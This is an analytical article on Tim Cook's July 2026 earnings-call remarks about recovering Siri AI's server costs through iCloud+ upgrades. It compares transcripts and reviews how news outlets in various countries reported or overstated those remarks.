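# Tim Cook's July 2026 remarks on the cost and pricing of Siri AI

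## Siri AI, iCloud+ and what Apple had said about limits before the call

Siri AI is the rebuilt version of Siri, the assistant on Apple's phones, tablets, computers and watches. Apple announced it on 8 June 2026 and released it, still in beta, on 14 September. It is free to use, but Apple pays to run it because some requests go to large AI models in data centers. On 30 July 2026, an analyst asked Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, how Apple was thinking about recovering that cost. Cook replied that Apple had no complete plan, but that people who used Siri AI a lot would be able to buy a higher iCloud+ plan. iCloud+ is Apple's cloud storage subscription, which until 2026 people bought mainly to store their photos and backups.

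### What Siri AI does

The old Siri was best at short commands, such as setting a timer, while Siri AI can hold a conversation. In its announcement, Apple (2026) described a user who half remembers that a friend recommended a restaurant and asks Siri AI, which searches messages, emails and photos to find the name. Siri AI can also use what is on the screen, so someone who gets a text about a potluck can ask what to bring and then have Siri AI add a recipe to the Notes app. It looks up current information on the web, takes actions inside apps, answers questions about whatever is in front of the iPhone's camera, and drafts or edits text almost anywhere the user types. A separate Siri app saves conversations and syncs them across the user's devices.

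Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for all the AI features on its devices, including Siri AI. Others have little to do with an assistant. The Photos app can extend a picture past its original edges, the Safari browser can sort open tabs by topic, and Image Playground makes pictures from a written description. The distinction mattered in June, when Apple first mentioned usage limits. It said they would apply to "some" Apple Intelligence features, and readers had to guess whether Siri AI was one of them.

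Apple released Siri AI in stages. Developers could install a test version of iOS 27, the new iPhone software, on the day of the announcement, but they had to join a waitlist in the Settings app to use Siri AI, according to *How to Get iOS 27's New Siri AI* (2026), a guide from the Apple news site MacRumors. The first public beta followed on 13 July, as Hall (2026) reported that day in *iOS 27 public beta is here with Siri AI, iPhone speed upgrades*. Siri AI again had a waitlist and worked only in English, according to Thurrott's *Apple Releases First Public Beta for iOS 27, macOS 27, and More*. On 14 September Apple released the finished operating systems, with Siri AI as a beta in English and with French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish due in October (Apple, 2026). On 26 October Apple announced that more languages had arrived.

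Siri AI requires an iPhone 15 Pro or any model from the iPhone 16 on, and most iPads and Macs need an M1 chip or later. Apple also held the assistant back from China, where the company still had regulatory requirements to meet, and at first from iPhones and iPads in the European Union.

Siri AI is free on a supported device. Axios (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that Apple was not charging for the new AI features but would set daily limits because of the heavy use of servers. Free use of at least some features was therefore limited from the start.

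### Where the work happens

Inference means running a trained model to answer a request. Engineers measure a language model's input and output in tokens, which are pieces of text, often only parts of words. On-device processing is inference on the user's phone, tablet or computer. A server-side model runs in a data center because it is too large for the device.

Apple's new models, which it built with Google, run partly on the device and partly on servers through Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for running models without keeping users' data or letting Apple read it. Apple (2026) gave an example of each in its June release on Apple Intelligence as a whole. Call Context, a feature that brings up a confirmation code from the user's email when they phone an airline, runs entirely on the device. The new model behind Image Playground, which can make photorealistic pictures, runs on Private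 Cloud Compute.

Finding a confirmation code and making a picture in Image Playground may feel much the same to the user, but they are very different expenses for Apple. The search for the code runs on a chip the phone's owner has already bought, using electricity the owner pays for. Each picture takes up time on a server that Apple has to provide, so Apple's costs grow with use, while its revenue from selling the phone does not. The same is true of the part of Siri AI that depends on servers. An assistant that invites follow-up questions also gives its keenest users many more chances to add to those costs than one that sets timers.

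### iCloud+ before AI

Every Apple account includes 5GB of free online storage, which is not much for anyone who takes many photos. People who want more pay monthly for iCloud+, which comes in five sizes. The US prices below are from Apple's *iCloud+ plans and pricing*. The last column divides the price by the storage, counting a terabyte (TB) as 1,000GB.

| Storage | US price per month | Price per TB |
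|---|---|---|
| 50GB | $0.99 | $19.80 |
| 200GB | $2.99 | $14.95 |
| 2TB | $9.99 | $5.00 |
| 6TB | $29.99 | $5.00 |
| 12TB | $59.99 | $5.00 |

Some US states add tax. Apple announced the newest plans, 6TB and 12TB, in September 2023, according to MacRumors' *Apple Adds 6TB and 12TB iCloud+ Storage Tiers* (2023). Until then, the largest plan was 2TB. The three smaller plans cost the same in 2023 as they do in the table.

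iCloud+ subscribers get extras along with the storage. iCloud Private Relay hides their internet address from the websites they visit in Safari. Hide My Email creates stand-in addresses that forward to the real one, for use on sign-up forms. Subscribers can also use their own domain name for email, share the plan with up to five family members, and store recordings from home security cameras. Apple was already using these extras to sell the subscription in October 2025, when it put a banner for iCloud+ on its home page. Every plan included all five advertised perks, according to MacRumors' *Apple Highlights Five Perks for iPhone Users Who Pay for iCloud Storage* (2025).

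That made iCloud+ an unusual place to sell AI. A customer on the $0.99 plan had the same Private Relay and Hide My Email as one paying $59.99. Apart from storage, about the only thing that improved with price was the number of cameras: one at 50GB, five at 200GB and no limit from 2TB up. Someone with enough space for their photos had almost no reason to move to a bigger plan. A larger AI allowance would give them one, but they would have to buy the extra storage too, and the next plan above 2TB costs $20 a month more.

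Some customers noticed the mismatch right away. MacRumors published *iCloud+ Subscribers Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits in iOS 27* the day after the June announcement, and two of the most popular comments asked instead for a 500GB or 1TB plan to fill the gap between 200GB and 2TB. Another reader asked whether people who did not want the AI could get a discount.

### What Apple said in June

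Apple mentioned the limits at the bottom of a press release, in the last item of a list about availability. Some features, including image generation, "have daily usage limits because they rely on powerful server ..." Apple wrote. It added, "Increased access is available with most iCloud+ subscription plans." Apple said those plans also include Apple Intelligence support for compatible home cameras. Its overview of the day's news, *WWDC26* (2026), had nearly the same wording (WWDC is Apple's yearly conference for developers).

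Apple gave no numbers, so customers could not tell what the daily limit on pictures was or how much "increased access" would add. Shortly before the July call, MacRumors' *iPhone Users Who Pay for iCloud Storage* reported that Apple still had not disclosed the limits.

"Most" of the five iCloud+ plans could mean four or three. The day after the announcement, MacRumors took the phrase to mean that every plan except the $0.99 one might qualify, which would make $2.99 a month the lowest qualifying price. But Apple had described the plans with increased access as the ones that also include the camera features, and MacRumors later reported that those features required 2TB or more. If the same rule applied to the usage limits, the lowest qualifying price would be $9.99 a month, though the site said it was not clear whether it did. The difference matters for estimating what Apple might earn, since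 the higher price is more than three times the lower.

It was also unclear whether the limits applied to Siri AI. There were decent reasons to think they did. Siri AI is part of Apple Intelligence and relies partly on server-side models, which was the reason Apple gave for having limits, and the word "including" meant that the limits could cover features other than image generation. But image generation was the only example Apple gave. In its overview, Apple described the other new features as coming "in addition to Siri AI", as if the assistant were separate, and it didn't mention limits in its release about Siri AI.

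Apple's labels on individual features don't help decide between the two readings. On 1 December 2026 Apple still had the note "Usage limits may apply" under photo editing, Image Playground and a tool that builds automations from a description, but not under Siri AI's conversations. Yet Apple had confirmed in September that the assistant would have its own daily limits, as iClarified's *Apple Confirms Siri AI Will Have Daily Usage Limits* (2026) reported. A feature without the note could evidently still have limits, and the same caution applies to Apple's silence in June.

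More than seven weeks before Cook took the analyst's question, Apple had already said publicly that people could get more server-based AI by paying for iCloud+.

### The call of 30 July

Apple reports its results every three months and then holds a call in which its executives take questions from financial analysts, most of whom work for banks and advise investors on the stock. The executives prepare their opening remarks but answer questions live, which is one reason the answers can be less carefully worded than a press release.

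The call on 30 July covered the quarter that ended on 27 June. Apple (2026) reported revenue of $109.4 billion, 16% more than a year earlier. Services, which includes iCloud+, brought in $30.7 billion of that. Much of the questioning was about a shortage of advanced chips, which kept Apple from meeting demand for iPhones and Macs, and about fast-rising memory prices.

*One last time, this is Tim* (Snell, 2026), a full transcript on the Apple news site Six Colors, counts the July call as Cook's 90th with analysts and his last. Cook had been chief executive since 2011. In April Apple (2026) had named John Ternus, its head of hardware engineering, to succeed him on 1 September, when Cook would become executive chairman. *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook* (2026), an Associated Press report in ABC News, confirms that the handover took place on that date. Ternus was on the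 July call and took one question, about competition from other companies' AI devices. Cook told the analysts that Ternus would lead the calls from then on.

Cook was discussing the pricing of a product that would come out thirteen days after his successor took over. He also had little evidence to go on. By 30 July developers had been testing Siri AI for just over seven weeks, and the public beta, which had opened in English only and with a waitlist, had been running for seventeen days.

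## What Cook said on the 30 July call

Cook praised Siri AI in his opening remarks. He called early users' reviews "phenomenal" and said that Apple's latest models ran both on the device and on servers. Neither he nor Kevan Parekh, Apple's chief financial officer, discussed in their prepared remarks what those servers cost or who might pay for them. An analyst was the first to mention iCloud+, during the question session.

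### 30 July or 31 July

The call began at 2 pm Pacific time on Thursday 30 July, according to live notes by MacDailyNews (2026), an Apple news site. MacRumors' *Apple Reports 3Q 2026 Results* (2026), a minute-by-minute log, records Cook's first answer about the cost of AI at 2:39 pm and the end of the call at 3:01 pm.

Many outlets therefore dated the remarks 31 July, though they were reporting the same call. *Tim Cook 表示：未來 Apple Intelligence 與 Siri AI 要額外收費* (Cho, 2026), a report for the Hong Kong site ePrice, is timestamped 7:46 that Friday evening, about fourteen hours after Cook's first answer. Cook also gave an interview after the results came out, but FOX Business' *Apple posts record June quarter as iPhone sales surge* reports nothing from him about limits on Siri AI or its cost to users.

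### Michael Ng asks about recovering the cost

Michael Ng of Goldman Sachs, the second analyst to speak, asked about Apple's new leasing program and then asked three questions about AI at once. He asked what Apple had learned from the public beta, whether Siri AI would help sell iPhones over the holidays, and how usage in the beta was informing Apple's thinking about compute costs and "the ability to recover some of those costs through iCloud ...". Compute costs are what Apple pays for the chips, energy and rented servers that answer requests.

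Cook spent most of his answer on how well the beta had been received. He said feedback from developers and reviewers was "overwhelmingly positive" and called private AI that draws on a user's own context a very big idea. He gave no usage figures, although Ng had asked about usage, and did not answer the question about holiday sales.

In Snell's transcript, Cook then turns to the cost. He says it is early and adds, "I don't want to say that we have a complete plan for that." But he expects some people to want to use Siri AI a lot, "and so we will have some kind of upgrade possibilities on iCloud Plus". Customers can "buy up the stack" there, he says, and Apple will see how many do.

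The "that" in "a complete plan for that" refers to compute cost. Cook said in the next sentence that Apple would sell upgrades, but the company lacked a complete plan for the total cost, most of which might come from people who never paid for an upgrade.

Cook was agreeing to Ng's suggestion of iCloud+, so his answer is poor evidence that Apple had just chosen it as the way to charge. Ng had reason to suggest it, since Apple had tied increased access to iCloud+ in June. When Ng asked about recovering some of the costs, Cook replied that heavy users would be able to buy more, but he did not say how much of the cost their payments might cover.

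### Aaron Rakers asks about new markets

About 15 minutes later, Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo asked whether AI would open up new markets for Apple as it spread to "the edge", the industry's term for computing on or near the user's device. Cook said he saw enormous opportunities and was excited about Siri AI. He added that the ability to run "some percentage of requests on device" was "very strategic and sort of a competitive weapon, if you will".

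Cook didn't explain what made it a weapon. In the Fortune article *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call*, Oreskovic (2026) linked the remark to Apple's belief that on-device AI appeals to people who care about privacy. Cost is another plausible reason, since a company whose assistant runs entirely in data centers pays for every request. Cook may well have had both in mind, but Rakers had not asked about costs and Cook did not mention them, so the remark is weak evidence about pricing.

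The phrase "some percentage" is more useful because Cook was acknowledging that Siri AI could not do everything on the device, which is why there was a server bill. He did not give the percentage.

### Wamsi Mohan asks about capital spending

Wamsi Mohan of Bank of America then asked whether Siri AI would change Apple's capital intensity, which is roughly how much a company has to spend on long-lived assets, such as data centers, to produce its revenue. Mohan said Apple could do a lot of the work on its devices, but some requests still went to its own servers or to another company's.

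The answer mattered to investors. The week before, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had raised its forecast for the year's capital spending to more than $200 billion, and its shares had fallen 7%, Oreskovic reported. Apple's shares had done well in 2026, partly because the company had avoided spending on that scale.

Cook did not answer yes or no. He said Apple used "a hybrid model", with its own data centers and some third-party cloud, but did not name an outside provider or give proportions. He said Apple was spending "quite a bit more" on AI and that the spending appeared in more than one part of its accounts. "We'll see what Siri AI does from the cost side of it", he said, adding that people who used it a lot could also "move up on an iCloud plan". He called the balance "a bit uncertain at the moment".

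Mohan had not mentioned iCloud. Cook brought it up himself this time and set it directly against the cost of running Siri AI. That makes this exchange better evidence than Ng's that Apple's management thought of upgrades as a way to offset the server bill. Cook did not indicate how large either amount was, or whether Apple expected the upgrades to bring in more than the servers cost.

He also could not be sure how many people would be able to use Siri AI. A few minutes later, Samik Chatterjee of J.P. Morgan asked about the markets where Apple was withholding it. Cook said Apple was still working with the European Commission on a way to offer it on iPhones and iPads. In China, Apple had received approval the week before for its original Apple Intelligence features, such as the photo tool Clean Up, but was only at the "front end" of the work on Siri AI. Offering Siri AI in either market would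 give Apple more free users to pay for and more potential buyers of upgrades.

### How far the transcripts agree

Much of the later argument about these answers depended on a few words, so it matters whether Cook said them. *Q3 2026 Apple Inc Earnings Call*, a transcript from the site AllMind, gives each passage in a rough version with numbered speakers and a tidier one with their names. Both agree with Snell on the substance of all three answers. The phrases "complete plan", "buy up the stack", "competitive weapon" and "a bit uncertain" appear in every version.

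The small differences come mostly from the tidying. In the tidier version, Cook says there will be people who want to use Siri AI a lot, and only a comma separates this from his statement that Apple will have upgrades. The rough version and Snell's both have "and so" there, which makes heavy use the reason for the upgrades. Since those two agree, Cook very probably said "and so". In the answer to Mohan, Snell has "OCOGS" where the AllMind transcript has "COGS", short for cost of goods sold.

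Both transcripts have errors elsewhere. The tidier AllMind version changes Cook's "September quarter" to "Q3", but Apple's third quarter ended in June, so a reader could mistake his forecast of memory costs for a description of the quarter just finished. Snell's version puts a stray dollar sign before Apple's 1.5 billion paid subscriptions, so the figure reads as $1.5 billion.

The MacRumors log, typed during the call, is more condensed. It leaves out the "competitive weapon" remark and has heavy users moving up on an "iCloud band", while both full transcripts have "iCloud plan". Someone typing live could easily mishear "plan" as "band".

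### What Cook committed to and what he left out

Cook's only commitment was that Apple would have some way for heavy users to pay more through iCloud+, but he said "some kind of" upgrade and gave no date. Suhasini Chandramouli, Apple's director of investor relations, had opened the call with the usual warning that results could differ from executives' forecasts and that Apple did not have to update those forecasts.

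Cook did not specify the cost of Siri AI, the number of people who would upgrade, or the balance between the two. Apple had recently raised the prices of iPads and Macs, and when Rakers asked about demand, Cook said it was too early to know how customers would respond.

Cook also told Erik Woodring of Morgan Stanley that Apple sets prices by making a business judgment, without a formula, after considering long-term unit sales, revenue and profit margin. He was talking about hardware. But if Apple prices iCloud+ in a similar way, knowing exactly what the servers cost would not have been enough for it to decide what to charge for more AI.

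Cook did not give a price, a number of requests, or the iCloud+ plans that would qualify. He neither mentioned nor ruled out a separate AI subscription or a charge for basic Siri. His answer suggests that most people could use Siri AI without paying, because he described the upgrades as something for people who "want to use it a lot". On the day of the call, MacRumors' *Apple Plans Paid iCloud+ Upgrades for Heavy AI Users* (2026) said features like Siri AI were expected to remain free. That is a reasonable reading, but Cook did not promise it.

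The statement that Apple was "still studying costs, limits and subscriptions" is a reporter's summary. Cook did not say Apple was studying those three things, and he did not mention usage limits in any of his answers about AI. KNTS's *Apple may make heavy AI users pay through iCloud+* likewise says that Apple had not finalized prices, features or usage limits. That is a fair guess from Cook's remark "I don't want to say that we have a complete plan", but Apple could have settled some of those details by July without announcing them.

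### Existing plans or a new add-on

"Buy up the stack" could mean moving to a bigger iCloud+ storage plan that comes with more AI use, or keeping the same plan and paying extra for an AI add-on. An add-on would have let customers get more AI use without buying more storage, but people who already paid for a large plan would have faced a new charge.

MacRumors raised the possibility of add-ons within hours of the call. Ben Lovejoy made the fullest case for them in 9to5Mac's *Heavy Siri AI usage could cost more than we expected*. He wrote that people had generally assumed an iCloud+ subscription would be enough to get more Siri AI. He thought Cook's answer might mean that a subscription only gives customers the right to buy an add-on, because Cook would have spoken more plainly if higher limits came with the plans. But he admitted that Cook's wording was vague and might not mean this, and that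 Apple might still be deciding.

Cook's use of the future tense adds a little support for the add-on reading. He said Apple "will have" upgrade possibilities, although customers could already choose among five iCloud+ plans. But he could also have meant those plans, because Siri AI had not been released and the extra AI use that would come with a bigger plan was not yet available.

Lovejoy's argument from vagueness is weaker than it looks, because Cook was speaking live about a product still in testing and was vague about everything else to do with its cost. 9to5Mac also quoted only his answer to Ng. In his answer to Mohan, Cook said heavy users "move up on an iCloud plan", which fits going from 200GB to 2TB much better than buying an add-on. The word "stack" also suits a range of five increasingly large plans better than a single add-on.

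Apple's June announcement also suggests that the increased access was included in certain plans, because Apple wrote that those plans "also include" AI features for home cameras.

Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, interpreted Cook's remarks the same way. The day after the call, MacRumors' *2TB iCloud+ Plan to Feature Another Key Benefit With iOS 27* (2026) quoted Gurman as saying that the plan "isn't new" and that 2TB plans had higher Siri AI rate limits, which cap how much someone can use the service in a given period. MacRumors noted that Apple had not confirmed the part about 2TB, but Gurman's account fits both of Cook's answers and the June announcement.

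In July, Cook therefore more likely meant the existing storage plans, though "some kind of upgrade possibilities" left room for something else. Apple could have added an iCloud+ plan with more AI but no more storage, and customers would still have been buying a higher tier. In November, Apple used its existing plans. Most of them would include increased access at no additional cost, except in the UK, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says iCloud+ Plans Will Not Include Increased Siri AI Usage* (2026). Cook may have had that in mind on the call, or Apple may have decided on it over the next three and a half months.

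## How outlets in different countries read the remarks

Reporters mostly agreed about what Cook had said but disagreed about what it meant. Many quoted his answer to Ng that people could "buy up the stack". His later answer to Mohan, about upgrading an iCloud plan, got much less attention. Some outlets told readers to expect an optional upgrade, others said free Siri was ending, and a few replied that Apple had announced all this in June.

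Much of the disagreement was about whether Apple would reserve features for people who pay, which is what "paywall" usually means, or give everyone the same features and charge for more use. Apple's June statement about daily limits and increased access described charging for more use.

### What people expected before the call

In January, MacRumors' *Will Apple Charge for Its Siri Chatbot?* (2026) looked at how Google sold Gemini, its AI assistant, on Android phones. Google gave everyone a version that was cheaper to run and charged $20 a month for one that reasoned better and could handle longer documents. MacRumors thought Apple might also charge for a better model. At that stage it cited iCloud, which already had free and paid levels, only as an example of how to split a product.

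By June, the Wall Street Journal was reporting that Apple would launch a separate Siri app with a paid tier like ChatGPT's, according to KNTS's *Apple may give its new Siri a paid tier like ChatGPT*. KNTS stressed that Apple itself had not announced a price for Siri.

The day after Apple's June announcement, the German site Apfelpatient called iCloud+ the "lever" for Apple's AI business. It said Apple was giving customers another reason to move up to the next plan without charging for Siri itself. This was close to what Cook would say seven weeks later.

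Mark Gurman of Bloomberg made a forecast in mid-June that several other outlets picked up. iDrop News' *Will Apple Charge for Siri AI?* reports that he expected the features that existed before Siri AI, and those that use personal information on the device, to stay free and unlimited. He thought the conversational, general-knowledge and generative features "will eventually get rate limited and then require a fee". He described this as something he could see happening, citing the high cost of servers.

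"Require a fee" could mean that people pay once they reach the limit, or that they eventually pay to use those features at all. iDrop News leaned towards the first reading, suggesting that the fees might only buy higher limits. TechRadar ran the forecast under a headline about Apple locking the best parts of Siri AI behind a "ChatGPT-style paywall". Gurman had compared his forecast to ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's paid plans include both more use and more features, so the comparison doesn't show which reading is right.

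The forecast also passed through other outlets before it reached South Korea. Lee (2026) wrote in DigitalToday that TechRadar had reported that Gurman "told PhoneArena" about it. PhoneArena, a phone news site, had published a commentary on Gurman's views, which someone summarizing it second-hand could easily have presented as an interview.

### An optional upgrade and no finished plan

The most accurate reports of the July call were the least dramatic. MacRumors wrote that Apple was planning to let people pay for higher AI limits but had given no pricing details. On iGeeksBlog, KNTS wrote that Cook had confirmed the approach Apple was considering but not the final price. KNTS thought Apple was more likely to bundle higher limits with iCloud+ than to sell a separate Siri subscription, which fits both the transcript and the June statement.

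In *Tim Cook hints at iCloud Plus tier for AI power users*, a report for The Verge, Roth quoted the June statement and offered a guess that Apple might want to add tiers for heavy users. Nothing Cook said ruled this out.

In India, Free Press Journal's *Apple May Charge For Advanced Siri & AI Features In Future* was, if anything, too cautious. It said Apple was "exploring" more iCloud+ options and advised readers to treat the details as speculation until Apple made a formal announcement. But Cook had said Apple "will have" upgrades, and Apple had formally announced in June that most iCloud+ plans came with increased access. Only the size of the allowances, the price and the date were still open to speculation.

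*Apple abre la puerta a cobrar por Siri AI a los usuarios* (Luis A., 2026), an article on the Spanish site Teknófilo, has a fair headline about Apple opening the door to charging the people who use Siri AI most. The summary below it contains the looser claim that Apple was still studying costs, limits and subscriptions.

Some outlets advised readers on paying for Siri AI. tbreak's *Siri AI May Tell Power Users*, from the United Arab Emirates, advised them not to upgrade iCloud+ for Siri AI until Apple published each plan's allowance, and to choose a plan for its storage in the meantime. The US site Techlicious told likely heavy users to budget for an extra monthly cost. TelecomTalk (2026), in India, thought existing iCloud+ subscribers would probably get the AI at no extra charge, but did not know whether Apple would raise plan prices. tbreak's advice was the soundest of the three, because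 nobody outside Apple could yet tell how much AI use any plan would include.

### Paywalls and the end of free Siri

On the evening of the call, Digital Trends published *Apple's Siri AI is free, until you actually start using it* (Agarwal, 2026). Taken literally, the headline means that ordinary use would trigger a charge. In the summary, Agarwal makes the much milder claim that heavy users might eventually need a bigger iCloud+ plan to keep using Siri AI without limits. That is close to what Cook said, except that he never offered unlimited use on any plan.

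The Polish site Telepolis said in its headline that the new Siri was "not for everyone" and that Apple was considering paid access (Banasiak, *Nowa Siri nie dla każdego. Apple rozważa płatny dostęp*). Cook had not suggested excluding people who didn't pay. Polish iPhone owners did face being left out, but because Apple was withholding Siri AI from iPhones and iPads throughout the European Union.

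In Phonegram's *Is Apple imposing paid subscriptions to use advanced Siri intelligence via iCloud?*, the Arabic-language site iPhoneIslam described Cook's remarks as revealing hints. "Imposing" in the title is a strong word for an upgrade that people could decline.

PhoneArena (2026) said it had predicted in June that Siri would get a paywall, and wrote that "now the CEO has said it himself", but Cook had not said this. Later, the article gave a better description of what Apple might do. It explained that Google and Samsung already offered a limited free version of Gemini with paid tiers above it, and that the thing to watch was where Apple set the limit on free use. PhoneArena seems to have used "paywall" to mean any kind of charge.

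PhoneArena's complaint about timing was stronger. Apple had advertised Apple Intelligence since 2024 as a built-in reason to buy a newer iPhone, and was talking about payment only as the improved Siri approached release. Apple had published its terms on 8 June, so PhoneArena was wrong that the subject had only just come up, but people who bought a phone in 2024 or 2025 could not have known those terms. PhoneArena asked Apple to publish the free limit before people upgraded their phones.

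In Hong Kong, Cho made firmer claims. The ePrice headline was that Apple Intelligence and Siri AI would cost extra in future, and Cho reported that Cook had "confirmed" daily AI limits for each iCloud+ plan, though Cook had not mentioned limits. Cho also included a table in which every plan brought more AI use than the one below it, starting with the 50GB plan. Apple had promised increased access only on "most" plans, so the cheapest might well have brought no increase. Yet Cho accurately translated Cook's remark that Apple had no complete plan, which is hard to reconcile with confirmed limits.

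Tech2, another Indian outlet, wrote that Cook had not explained how Apple would make its "Plus or Pro tier" Siri AI plans. The wording implied that Apple was making such plans. Plus and Pro are OpenAI's names for paid versions of ChatGPT, which Tech2 mentioned in the same passage. Someone who read only that article would have thought Cook had announced two subscriptions and left out the details.

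Techlicious warned that some features of the new Siri might require payment. It thought the most likely were image and video generation and agents that carry out long tasks, because they need the most computing power. That is a sensible guess about which features are expensive, but Apple had said in June that image generation would have a daily limit, which means people could use it without paying.

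The two most popular comments under MacRumors' report made fun of the idea that anyone would pay for more Image Playground. The third most popular predicted that Apple would get people hooked on AI and then raise the price.

### Whether heavy users would have to pay

Axios updated its story, which is now headlined *Tim Cook says heavy Siri users may have to pay extra* (2026), and the earlier headline seems to have been broader. The German news aggregator AInauten has a page titled *Tim Cook says Apple may charge for AI Siri*, and its summary has the "Why it matters" label that Axios puts in its stories. If Axios originally used that headline, the update was an improvement, because Cook had talked about paying only in connection with people who use Siri AI a lot.

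Even the updated headline differs a little from Cook's answers, since he said that people could buy more use and Axios wrote that they might have to. Apple's limits were daily, so someone who ran out could presumably wait until the next day, and would have to pay only if they kept running out and didn't want to wait. Someone who already had a large iCloud+ plan might get more use at no extra charge. "May have to" allows for both cases, so it is a reasonable summary.

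Other outlets were less careful. Qué!, a Spanish news site, wrote in its headline that Cook was hinting at AI limits, but in its summary that he had "confirmed" free limits and a paid option. Qué!'s *Siri de pago* ("Paid Siri", 2026) did at least tell its Spanish readers that Europe would not get the assistant for now.

In the Philippines, NoypiGeeks wrote that heavy users might eventually need iCloud+ for higher limits and more features, and that free users could face restrictions or slower performance. Apple had announced the restrictions, but neither Cook nor the June statement had mentioned slower performance for free users. Some companies do manage demand that way.

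### The 9to5Mac argument

Ben Lovejoy made the case for a paid add-on in 9to5Mac on 3 August, four days after the call. Because some requests incur the cost of using Apple's or Google's servers, he expected Apple to do as chatbot companies do and offer limited use for free while charging heavy users monthly. He also questioned the assumption that an iCloud+ subscription would be enough to get more use, citing Cook's vagueness.

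Lovejoy's 9to5Mac article is correct about cost, but it treats it as a general assumption that most plans came with increased access. Apple had published this in June, which the article doesn't mention.

The omission weakens the argument from Cook's vagueness. If the add-on reading is right, Cook changed a published offer during a live answer without saying so. It seems more likely that he was vague because the offer was already public and he saw no need to repeat it. An add-on was still possible, but Lovejoy's conclusion does not follow from what Cook said. Lovejoy's fallback, that Apple had not decided but was considering an add-on, has a similar problem. Cook said that Apple lacked a complete plan for its costs, but he did not say that an add-on was one of the options.

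The headline could still have been right without any add-on. If a subscriber on the $2.99 plan expected plenty of Siri AI but found that only the 2TB plan included enough, upgrading would cost $7 more a month and would pay for storage as well as AI.

Lovejoy admitted that none of this meant much until people knew how often they used Siri AI and when they would reach the limit. But he pointed out that most people who find chatbots useful for more than the occasional task have ended up paying for one. That comparison may not apply to Siri AI. In its June commentary, PhoneArena reported that the assistant handled quick questions well but could not match existing chatbots at deep research, coding or large PDFs. If people kept doing their most demanding work elsewhere, fewer would reach Apple's limits.

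### How the add-on claim changed

MacRumors, which raised the idea before Lovejoy did, wrote that there "may also be" iCloud+ add-ons for AI, and PhoneArena repeated this in almost the same words. Both sites had just explained that iCloud+ plans would come with higher limits, so "also" means the add-ons would be an extra purchase on top of those plans.

Cho similarly suggested that Apple might later sell one-off packs of tokens or a separate AI subscription. Cook had not mentioned token packs.

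MacRumors had expected the plans to include higher limits, but in Lovejoy's version the add-on replaced them. His version is a much worse deal for customers, and it is based on the same few words from Cook.

About twelve hours later the argument appeared in Chinese, in IT之家's *库克称苹果正评估算力成本，Siri AI额度方案尚未完善* (2026), which the portal Sina republished. IT之家, or IT Home, is a Chinese technology news site. It credited 9to5Mac and kept the tentative wording, but it made three changes:

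- Lovejoy had called the add-on "one reading" and described it as his own suspicion. IT之家 attributed it to "some views", as if several people had reached the same conclusion.
- Lovejoy thought Cook's vagueness seemed deliberate, and this was part of his case for expecting bad news. In Chinese, Cook's wording was just "a bit vague".
- The new headline was that Cook said the plan for Siri AI allowances was not complete. He had said this about compute cost.

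Sina's copy is also missing Cook's reply to Goldman Sachs. It includes the line that introduces the reply but not the reply itself, so readers there saw an interpretation of his words without the quotation.

### Whether the remarks were news

Gurman was dating Apple's plan to the June conference when he said it "isn't new", and MacRumors now wrote that Cook had "reiterated" it. PCMag's *Apple's New AI Tools May Require an iCloud+ Upgrade for Extended Usage* also said that Apple had raised the subject before.

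Apple had made the basic arrangement public before Cook spoke. Its written statement of 8 June mentioned the limits, and iDrop News reported that Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, had also mentioned them in the conference keynote. Several outlets still presented Cook's remarks as the first disclosure.

| Outlet | What it called a first | Does it hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| Techlicious | Apple confirming that it plans to charge for any part of the new Siri | Mostly: the June statement did not name Siri AI |
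| NoypiGeeks | Cook hinting that Siri AI could have a paid component | Yes, if "Siri AI" means the assistant alone |
| PhoneArena | Apple publicly attaching a bill to the assistant | Only loosely: Cook gave no price |
| AInauten | Apple confirming that it will charge for the AI-powered Siri | No: Cook spoke only of people who use it a lot |

The argument for calling the remarks news is that Apple's June statement did not mention Siri AI. In one answer on the call, Cook discussed both the cost of Siri AI and heavy users moving to a bigger plan. Prompted by Ng, he also became the first person at Apple to publicly connect the upgrades with recovering the cost of servers. In June, Apple had not said that subscriptions were supposed to help pay for the servers.

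The same outlets weakened their case by overlooking or contradicting what Apple had already announced. Techlicious wrote that Apple had not said whether current iCloud+ subscribers would get any of the extra capacity, but Apple had said that most plans included some. It also wrote that the home-camera tool lets Siri describe footage and that Apple had already said the tool would require a paid subscription. By that account, Apple had decided to charge for one part of Siri before the call. NoypiGeeks listed several features with limits and wrote that people might be able to raise them through iCloud+ "in the future", as though Apple had not yet offered this.

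Some outlets left the remark out entirely. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) published *库克最后一次苹果电话会议* (2026), a list of twelve main points from the results and the call, less than an hour and a half after the call ended. It covered memory suppliers, chip shortages, the good reviews of Siri AI and the work of bringing Apple's AI features to China, but not iCloud+. The most likely reason is that Siri AI had no approval or release date in China, so its price there was not yet a pressing issue.

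Gurman's comment also made a new claim, that 2TB plans had higher limits for Siri AI. In June he had expected Apple to limit the conversational features "eventually", which suggests he did not think it had announced such limits yet. By the end of July he was describing higher limits for Siri AI as part of a plan that went back to June. He may have learned more in between, or he may have been reading the June statement more broadly. He did not say in the comment whether the 200GB plan would have higher limits too.

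## How a Siri AI request comes to cost Apple money

Most outlets that argued about who would pay for Siri AI took its running cost for granted. Apple has not published that cost, but its June 2026 technical documents explain which requests add to it. With a few assumptions, they also allow a rough estimate of how large it could be.

### From the spoken words to the answer

In Apple's example, someone is trying to recall a restaurant that a friend recommended. Suppose they also ask Siri AI aloud whether the restaurant would suit a group of eight with two vegetarians.

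The phone first turns the speech into text. In its June account of the new models, Apple describes one that improves dictation and produces more expressive voices. This model runs on the device, so on phones that have it, recognizing and generating speech doesn't add to Apple's server costs.

Software that Apple calls the system orchestrator then coordinates the work. According to *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* (Rijo, 2026), it uses an on-device index of the device's contents, organized by meaning, and an on-device toolbox of app actions. The phone can probably find the friend's message by itself.

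Deciding whether the restaurant suits the group is harder. If the models on the phone can't do it, the phone sends the question to Private Cloud Compute, along with any information needed to answer it, such as the text of the friend's message. A larger model there writes a reply and sends it back, and this server work is the part of the request Apple pays for.

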